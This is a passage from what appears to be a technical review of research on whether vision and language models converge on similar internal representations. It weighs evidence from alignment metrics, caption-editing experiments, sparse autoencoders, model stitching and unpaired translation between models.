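| Layer 1 calibrated on its own | 0.39 | 0.44 |

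The larger model is more aligned with the vision model at layer 1. Taking the maximum over layers before calibrating reverses the models' ranking, because the alignment expected by chance is high at the larger model's second layer.

Real models show the same pattern. For each of four model families, the paper measured how consistently CKA rises with model size, on a scale from −1 to 1. Calibrating the maximum changed this trend from 0.68 to −0.85 for LLaMA, from 0.89 to −0.02 for BLOOMZ and from 0.88 to 0.18 for OpenLLaMA. The trend hardly changed for Pythia (0.93 to 0.89), whose raw scores had grown faster than the threshold. When the paper instead fixed the layer in advance, at either the middle or the end of the network, calibration preserved the direction of the trend in all four families.

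This critique persuasively explains how the trend could disappear, but the evidence has gaps. The LLaMA and OpenLLaMA comparisons include only three model sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. The mechanism also doesn't fully explain the results, because calibrating each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA trend, which the paper had not predicted.

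Preprocessing matters at least as much. Huh and colleagues truncated extreme coordinates before comparing vectors, because transformers often produce a few very large ones. With truncation, and after subtracting the average chance score, the trend for BLOOMZ at middle depth was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for the nearest-neighbour score. Without truncation, both trends reversed, to −1.00 and −0.92. Whether larger BLOOMZ models align better or worse with vision models thus depends on how a few coordinates are treated, even for the nearest-neighbour score, whose trend remained after calibration.

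Koepke and colleagues suggest that the supposedly local and global results both reflect the same coarse overlap. Ten neighbours among about a thousand items make up the nearest 1%, which is a broad neighbourhood, and CKA depends mostly on a few main directions of variation. If both scores mainly reflect coarse structure, the difference between them after calibration comes from how each handles chance, and need not mean that models converge on neighbours but not on distances. The critique of calibration and the ImageNet results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

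The discrepancy between the models can't be explained by different formulas for converting the same relations into distances. Two contrastive losses can lead to different formulas, as with kernels that use the PMI and kernels that use the underlying ratio. Models at a shared optimum could therefore have different distances, but the order of those distances would be the same. *From Plato to Aristotle* tested this on 136 pairs by fitting one model's squared distances to the other's, first with a straight line and then with any curve that never decreases. The curve typically explained at most about 0.1% more of the discrepancy than the line, so the models differ in which items they place further apart.

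### Whether vision models move towards language

CKA and the mutual nearest-neighbour score are symmetric, so they cannot show whether one modality is approaching the other. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2026) looks for a direction with an asymmetric score called cycle-kNN. Starting from an image–caption pair, it finds the ten captions nearest to the pair's caption, takes the image paired with each, and finds that image's ten nearest images. The cycle succeeds if the original image is among them. The reverse cycle goes through the images first and returns through the captions.

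On 1,024 WIT pairs, the cycle through language first succeeded 57.7% of the time on average and the reverse cycle 56.6%, compared with roughly 9% for unrelated representations. Zhang and colleagues report a mean gap of 0.010 (p < 0.05). The language-first cycle succeeded more often in 530 of 638 pairings of a vision model with a language model (83.1%). Comparisons of language models with models of three-dimensional shapes gave a gap of 0.030 in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues infer that representations of all modalities converge towards the structure of language.

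The gap is consistent but tiny, and the 638 combinations reuse the same 51 models, so they are far from independent. Differences in method can affect scores much more. Zhang and colleagues' mean mutual nearest-neighbour score between vision and language is 0.385, more than twice Huh and colleagues' highest score for the same number of WIT pairs and the same k.

An exact shared optimum predicts no gap, because the kernels would be identical and so would the two cycles. Category agreement can easily produce a gap. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, a difference in how tightly items cluster was enough to make one direction succeed more often, even though neither representation had moved towards the other. An information cap is also compatible with a gap if captions leave out details that separate otherwise similar images, because the captions may then form tighter clusters.

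The evidence for an attractor is weaker still because the gap did not vary with model size, across models from 5.7 million to 72 billion parameters. If vision models were converging on the structure of language as they improved, one would expect the gap to change with scale. All the measurements come from finished models. Tracking the gap during training would test more directly whether vision models move toward the structure of language, but Zhang and colleagues leave that to future work.

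## Experiments that change the inputs or look for a translation between models

Comparing trained models on a fixed set of image–caption pairs shows how much they agree, but not what limits their agreement. Researchers have therefore varied one factor at a time, such as caption length or the choice of images, and recorded how agreement changed. Others have searched for a map that translates one model's vectors into another's.

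Most of these experiments change only the inputs given to trained models. Lengthening the test captions tests a condition behind premise 1, that an image and its caption identify the same state of the world. If vague captions were the only obstacle, precise ones should bring OpenLLaMA and DINOv2 close to perfect agreement. Longer test captions can't change OpenLLaMA's training loss, so they can't directly test whether that loss shares an optimum with DINOv2's.

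### Richer captions

Huh and colleagues tested the effect of caption length using Densely Captioned Images, a set of photographs with long descriptions. They instructed Llama-3-8B-Instruct to condense each description to several lengths and keep as much of the important visual information as possible. The average alignment between vision and language models rose with caption length. They suggest that fuller captions bring the image-caption pairs closer to the one-to-one match that their proof requires.

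Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini write seven descriptions of each image, ranging from one sentence of fewer than 15 words to a text of more than 1,000. They then compared DINOv2-base with 12 language models. On the 1,024 Wikipedia images, longer captions raised the RSA between the modalities from 0.48 to 0.64 and the CKA from 0.66 to 0.82, but both measures leveled off at about 250 words. Pairs of language models given the same captions had an RSA between 0.92 and 0.99 at every length. On ImageNet, agreement between the modalities leveled off somewhere between 100 and 250 words.

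Huh and colleagues and Koepke and colleagues draw different conclusions from compatible results. Huh and colleagues asked whether agreement between the modalities rises as captions become more detailed, and Koepke and colleagues found that it does. Koepke and colleagues also compared this agreement with the agreement within each modality, and found that longer captions stop helping well before the gap closes. The remaining gap was much smaller when measured by CKA than by RSA. On ImageNet, the CKA between the modalities reached 83% to 92% of the CKA between vision models.

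Even Gemini's one-sentence captions produced more agreement than the original Wikipedia captions, many of which barely describe the picture. In the larger Wikipedia collection, for example, 2,361 entries have the caption "Town hall". The original captions also lowered the agreement between language models, to 0.75 for a pair from different families. A caption's relevance therefore matters as well as its length, which fits Herbst and colleagues' success with cleaner captions.

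Koepke and colleagues infer from the plateau that the two kinds of model organise the same details differently. The plateau could also arise because the researchers turn each caption into one vector by averaging the vectors of all its tokens. A ten-word remark about the lighting makes up half of a 20-word caption but only 2% of a 500-word one. Each token's vector also depends on the words before it, so the remark's influence won't shrink in exact proportion, but it may still shrink as the caption gets longer. The high agreement between language models doesn't rule this out, because the same averaging applies to all of them.

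Tjandrasuwita and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Understanding the Emergence of Multimodal Representation Alignment* by controlling how much information the two modalities share. They found that unshared information lowers the attainable alignment. This supports an information cap, but it doesn't show that the cap accounts for the whole gap between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA. The plateau in the caption experiments suggests that something else contributes.

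### Removing content and averaging out wording

He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, edited the images and captions. They tested eight pairs of models, each with a DINOv2 model and a language model from the BLOOM or OpenLLaMA family, using 1,000 photographs from COCO. For their main score, they fitted a linear map from one model's vectors to the other's on four fifths of the items, used it to predict the vectors for the remaining fifth, and correlated the predictions with the true values. Stretching a representation affects this score much less than it affects the nearest-neighbour score, which makes it a closer test of linear equivalence, the relation in premise 3.

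Turning the photographs grey or rotating them by 15 degrees didn't lower the score for the original eight pairs. Removing the background lowered it, and removing the foreground objects lowered it further. In a replication with three other families of language models, grey images caused a small but significant drop, perhaps because captions often mention colours. Measured by CKA, the drop from removing the background was not significant. On the whole, agreement depends on the objects and scenes that captions describe, not on the style of the picture, as expected if the models share content that both images and text convey.

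The caption edits are harder to interpret. He and colleagues cut captions down to their nouns or to their nouns and verbs, or shuffled their words. For the original eight pairs, these edits lowered the score only when the map predicted language vectors from images, and shuffling lowered it most. He and colleagues conclude that word order carries meaning that the models share. But a random word order also adds variation to the language vectors that no image could predict, which would lower the score only in that direction. Shuffled sentences are also unlike the text that language models train on. In the replication, all three edits lowered the score in both directions, so unpredictable variation in the language vectors can't be the whole explanation.

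Averaging gives cleaner evidence about wording. COCO has five human captions for each photograph, and He and colleagues had Gemini write ten more. The score rose as they averaged the vectors of more captions for the same photograph, and it flattened at about ten. Averaging the vectors of several images generated for one caption also raised the score, up to about seven images. When they shuffled the pairs, the score stayed near zero however many vectors they averaged, so averaging alone doesn't create agreement.

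A short calculation shows why averaging should help. Suppose that the scene determines half of the variance in a caption's vector and that the choice of words, which no image can predict, determines the other half. Even a perfect prediction from the image then has a correlation of only √0.5, or 0.71, with the vector. If the wordings are independent, averaging m captions divides the variance due to wording by m, and the highest possible correlation becomes

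√(m / (m + 1)).

This is 0.91 for five captions and 0.95 for ten, so more captions would add little. The calculation also explains why averaging captions mainly helped to predict language from images, while averaging images mainly helped to predict images from language. In both cases, averaging removes unpredictable variation from the target.

So wording is one reason single captions agree poorly with images. This supports Balestriero and LeCun's account of features that only one modality has. It also means that premise 1 fails partly because OpenLLaMA's representation encodes style as well as content. Averaging removes the style, which hides this failure but doesn't make the two training objectives any more alike.

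He and colleagues also tested finer distinctions with Pick-a-Pic, a dataset in which people choose between two generated images for the same prompt. Across 1,000 prompts, the preferred images scored higher with the prompt than the rejected ones for all eight pairs of models. The researchers take this as evidence that the models share subtle distinctions of meaning. A simpler explanation is that people often reject an image because it omits something in the prompt. The image and the text then describe different scenes, so even two perfect models should represent them differently.

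### Changing the training objective

Premise 1 is mainly about training objectives, so the most relevant experiments compare models with different ones. In *Training Objective Drives the Consistency of Representational Similarity Across Datasets*, Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues (2025) studied whether image models that are similar on one dataset are also similar on another, and found that this depends mainly on the training objective. If a shared population optimum fixed the kernel, two models would be similar on every dataset. If they are similar only on some kinds of images, they match at most locally or partially, and a score from 1,024 Wikipedia pairs may not carry over to other pictures.

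*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* compares objectives across modalities, using 30 representations from language models, text embedding models, image models and models trained on image–text pairs. A regression on all 435 pairs estimates how ten properties of the models, including their size, objective and amount of training data, relate to alignment. Alignment was much higher when both objectives concerned text, and lower when one concerned text and the other images. It was also higher when the less extensively trained model of a pair had more training data. These are correlations among existing models, whose properties tend to vary together, so they don't isolate the effect of the objective.

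He and colleagues came closer to isolating it by comparing three vision transformers of the same size, all trained on the same ImageNet data. The model trained with AugReg, a recipe for training classifiers with heavy image distortion and regularisation, aligned better with the language models than DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, and DeiT, a classifier that learns partly from another network. Since AugReg and DeiT both learn to classify, the difference in their alignment must come from other parts of the recipe. More data didn't always help. DINOv2, trained on a larger dataset, aligned better than DINO, but an AugReg model trained on a larger version of ImageNet aligned worse than the one trained on the smaller version.

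These differences are hard to reconcile with the idea that every good objective leads to the same representation. They fit better with the view that the training procedure determines which of many adequate representations a model learns. However, He and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate the effects of the objective from those of the data.

### Which inputs produce agreement

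An average score can hide large differences between inputs. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026), Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues asked whether vision models agree more with language models on images where the vision models agree with one another. They compared 12 language models with four large vision transformers on the same 1,024 Wikipedia pairs that Huh and colleagues used. The vision models were DINOv2, CLIP, CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet labels, and a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns to reconstruct hidden parts of images.

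The researchers first rotated the four models' vectors to bring them as close as possible to a common average. Rotation leaves each kernel unchanged, so it can't create agreement by stretching the representations. An image's dispersion is the mean distance of its four rotated vectors from the average. The researchers then selected sets of images with low dispersion, sets with high dispersion and sets chosen regardless of dispersion. Within each set, they measured vision–language alignment using a version of CKA that counts only close neighbours.

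The low-dispersion images gave the highest alignment for all four vision models, up to twice as high as the other sets for DINOv2 and the fine-tuned CLIP. Hosseini and colleagues also removed a quarter of the images and recalculated the alignment on the remaining 768. Removing the most dispersed quarter raised alignment for every pair of a vision model and a language model, and removing the least dispersed quarter lowered it.

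Part of this effect follows from geometry. If four vision models place an image in four different positions relative to other images, a language model can match at most one of them exactly, which limits their average agreement with it. The experiment shows that this limit matters in practice. Some of the disagreement between vision and language models comes from differences among the vision models, which a theory based only on what captions leave out would not explain.

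To see whether dispersion is a property of the image or of the chosen models, Hosseini and colleagues computed it from three of four vision models and used it to predict how far the fourth would deviate. The correlations ranged from 0.21 for DINOv2 to 0.43 for CLIP. All were statistically significant, but dispersion in three models accounted for only 4% to 18% of the variance in the fourth's deviation. Two of the four models had also learned from captions, so the similarity between their representations isn't purely visual. And because dispersion is an absolute distance, an image that lies close to the centre of every model's representation can have a low value even if its direction from the centre differs between models. Hosseini and colleagues do not establish which visual features lead models to represent an image similarly.

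The uneven agreement bears on premise 2. Models at an optimum that fixes the kernel should agree on every image, but models still approaching it could agree more on common or clear images, for which they have better training data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* tests a version of this idea on single English words, whose frequencies are easy to measure. Language models and text embedding models agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones, and alignment fell roughly in proportion to 1/√f, where f is a word's frequency. Estimation error normally shrinks at this rate, halving when the amount of data quadruples. The trend held when the comparison included only words that form a single token in every model, or only words of one part of speech.

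This suggests that part of the disagreement between text models is noise that more data would reduce. However, the study ran its frequency test only on text models. A vision model and a language model can each become more accurate at their own training task without becoming more similar, because they may be approaching different targets.

### Sparse features

The comparisons so far use the vectors as the networks produce them. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* proposes that models share something simpler, namely which attributes each object has. It starts from the linear representation hypothesis, on which a representation is approximately a weighted sum of directions for the attributes present in the input:

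f(x) = A z(x) + noise.

Here z(x) has one coordinate per attribute, most of them zero, and the columns of A are the attributes' directions. Apart from noise, the inner product of two representations is z(x)ᵀAᵀA z(x′), which depends on the model's matrix A. Two models could share z but have different matrices. They would then be related by a linear map but have different kernels, which is the same mismatch between premises 3 and 4.

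For example, suppose one model stores "dog" as (1, 0) and "beach" as (0, 1), while another stores "dog" as (1, 0) and "beach" as (0.5, 0.87). A picture of a dog indoors and a picture of an empty beach have a cosine similarity of 0 in the first model and 0.5 in the second. If we could recover the attributes and give each its own coordinate, the similarity would be 0 in both.

A sparse autoencoder attempts this recovery by learning to rebuild a vector from a few active features chosen from a large dictionary. For each of the 30 representations, the study trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features, of which 32 were active at once for text models, 64 for image–text models and 128 for image models. It then compared the items' nearest neighbours in the sparse features with those in the original vectors, using ten random samples of 1,000 COCO items.

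With k = 10, the overlap was usually higher for the sparse features, especially between models of different modalities. The gain was large for the MAE image models, which had agreed poorly with other models before. The pattern also appeared on two other image–caption datasets. In a separate test, the study paired the features of two models one to one to maximise their correlation. The resulting correlation was thousands of standard deviations above the level for shuffled items, although agreement on broad categories alone would also exceed that level.

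With k = 100, however, the sparse features consistently agreed less than the original vectors did. The study attributes this to agreement being local, since 100 neighbours out of 1,000 is a broad neighbourhood. The processing may also have contributed, because it discarded features that were active on more than 10% of the data. Those would include broad distinctions such as "indoors", which large neighbourhoods depend on.

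The gain at k = 10 makes it plausible that some of the measured disagreement comes from the coordinates in which models store shared attributes, but it doesn't establish that these attributes are real properties of the world. As the study acknowledges, different autoencoders can divide the same representation into different features, and none of the identifiability theorems discussed earlier guarantees that an autoencoder finds the true ones. A simpler step, subtracting each model's average vector and rescaling the result, also increased alignment for nearly every pair, so shared attributes aren't always needed to explain why processing changes agreement.

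### Stitching a vision model to a language model

Model stitching compares two networks by feeding the early layers of one into the later layers of the other through a small trained layer. If the combined network performs well, the two halves are compatible up to whatever transformation the new layer can compute. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi used stitching to connect networks trained on different image datasets and found that early layers were more interchangeable than late ones, according to Huh and colleagues.

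Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) extended the method to images and text in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*. They kept a vision encoder and a language model fixed and trained only a linear projection from image vectors to language model inputs. According to He and colleagues, the combined system could caption images and answer questions about them without further multimodal training. Koh and colleagues (2023) found that a linear map can also connect the models in the opposite direction. The vision-language system LLaVA used a small nonlinear network instead of a linear projection.

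These results are striking because a single matrix connects two complicated networks. They show that an image vector contains information that a language model can use after a linear transformation. But they are weak evidence for a shared optimum, for several reasons.

A fitted matrix can match two sets of vectors exactly even when they are paired at random. Suppose we want to map OpenLLaMA's vectors, which have 3,200 numbers each, onto DINOv2's. If 1,024 caption vectors are linearly independent, some matrix sends each of them exactly to the DINOv2 vector of its image, and another matrix does so after we shuffle the images at random. A perfect fit on these pairs is therefore no evidence that the two models' representations are related, and the map has to be tested on new pairs. He and colleagues scored their maps on held-out items and repeated the analysis with shuffled pairs.

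Even if a fitted map works on new items, the models' kernels may not match. An exact linear map relates models A and C from the start of the report, but they have different nearest neighbours. A fitted map can also ignore whatever the models represent differently. To caption a photograph as "a dog on a beach", the language model only needs the information that there is a dog and a beach, so the projection can discard how the vision model arranges dog breeds.

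In addition, much of the processing happens in the language model, after the projection. Its layers can turn an unfamiliar input into the right words even if this input lies far from the model's own representation of a matching caption. Koepke and colleagues cite Smith and colleagues' *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (2025), in which stitched networks could still function although their internal representations were misaligned.

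An identifiability theorem allows a stricter test. For two language models with the same vocabulary and the same predictions, the proof of linear identifiability gives the map between their representations as A = (L L′⁻¹)ᵀ, where L and L′ contain only differences between unembeddings. We can therefore calculate A without using any text representations, then check whether it sends one model's representation of a text to the other's. Because nothing is fitted, a failure would be evidence that the models don't meet the theorem's conditions. There is no such formula for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, because they have no shared outputs from which to calculate the map.

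### Translation without pairs

A translation is more informative if researchers find it without matching pairs, because the method can't memorise which items belong together. Huh and colleagues suggest that converging representations should make such translations possible.

Jha and colleagues (2025) translated between text embedding models in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. Their method relies on cycle consistency, the requirement that translating a vector into another model's space and back returns the original vector. This requirement alone doesn't identify the right translation, because a map that swaps cats with dogs on the way out and swaps them again on the way back also satisfies it. A method has to use the shape of the two sets of vectors to rule out such a map, much as the theorem of Sturma and colleagues uses the shapes of the latents' distributions.

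Successful translation shows that independently trained text models arrange texts similarly enough for the shapes of those arrangements to identify the translation. However, all of these models process text, so they can share vocabulary, style and word statistics that images lack. The result supports the claim that models agree within a modality, but does not establish whether vision and language models agree with each other.

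Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) addressed that case in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, which matches images and language without paired examples by comparing the relations within one modality with those within the other. Suppose a vision model assigns cat and dog a similarity of 0.8, dog and bus 0.6, and cat and bus 0. A language model gives three unidentified words, p, q and r, similarities of 0.6 for p and q, 0.8 for q and r, and 0 for p and r. Only one of the six possible assignments fits, with p as bus, q as dog and r as cat. If cat and bus had been equally similar to dog, we could have swapped them without detecting the error.

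This kind of matching tests the kernel more strictly than stitching does, because there is no matrix to adjust. It also succeeds only if the relations between categories are similar in both models, so it is not enough for each model to place dogs near dogs.

The experiments used CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, which have 100 classes each. That allows about 10¹⁵⁸ assignments of labels, so finding a good one is hard. But vision and language models agree best on category labels. When Koepke and colleagues reduced each ImageNet class to its average vector, the RSA between the modalities was 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. They argue that blind matching doesn't extend to real-world image–text data, where each picture has many valid captions and the differences are finer. Models can agree on a hundred class averages and still disagree extensively about individual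 images, as their tests with larger galleries showed.

### An orthogonal map between contrastive models

*Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026), by Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, presents the case closest to the theorems. According to Koepke and colleagues, it finds that an orthogonal map (a rotation or reflection) can translate between independently trained image–text contrastive models. An orthogonal map preserves every inner product, so this result concerns the kernel itself as well as the information in the vectors.

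We can derive such a map by adding one step to the proof of linear identifiability. A model like CLIP scores an image x and a caption y by f(x)·g(y), after scaling both vectors to length 1. Suppose that two such models have vectors of equal dimension and give every image–caption pair the same score. If the captions are varied enough, the equations for the scores imply that

f′(x) = A f(x) and g′(y) = (A⁻¹)ᵀ g(y).

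So far, A could be any invertible matrix, but f(x) and A f(x) must both have length 1 for every image. In two dimensions, a map that stretches space turns the unit circle into an ellipse, and an ellipse centred on the origin meets the circle in at most four points. If the images point in more than four directions, only a rotation or reflection keeps all their vectors at length 1. The same reasoning works in higher dimensions with more images. Rotations and reflections are orthogonal matrices, for which (A⁻¹)ᵀ equals A, so the map that translates the images must also translate the captions.

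A researcher can test this prediction by fitting a rotation to the two models' image vectors alone and then applying it, unchanged, to their caption vectors. A general linear map fitted to images would not be guaranteed to work on text. Gupta and colleagues' finding therefore supports premise 3 for this class of models more directly than successful captioning does for a stitched system.

The derivation assumes that the two models give the same scores, which independent training doesn't guarantee. If their datasets pair images and captions in different proportions, their optimal scores differ. CLIP also learns its temperature, the factor that scales the scores before the softmax. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* points out that the optimum then need not equal the PMI plus a constant. A good orthogonal fit between real models is consistent with nearly equal scores, but the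 theorem doesn't explain why different datasets and training runs would produce such scores.

The result also does not carry over to models trained on one modality. Both contrastive models learned from images paired with captions, so their training already encouraged them to place a photograph near its description. They perform the same task on the same kinds of input, which is the case linear identifiability describes. DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA share neither a task nor a score, and the derivation does not predict a rotation, or any other linear map, between them.
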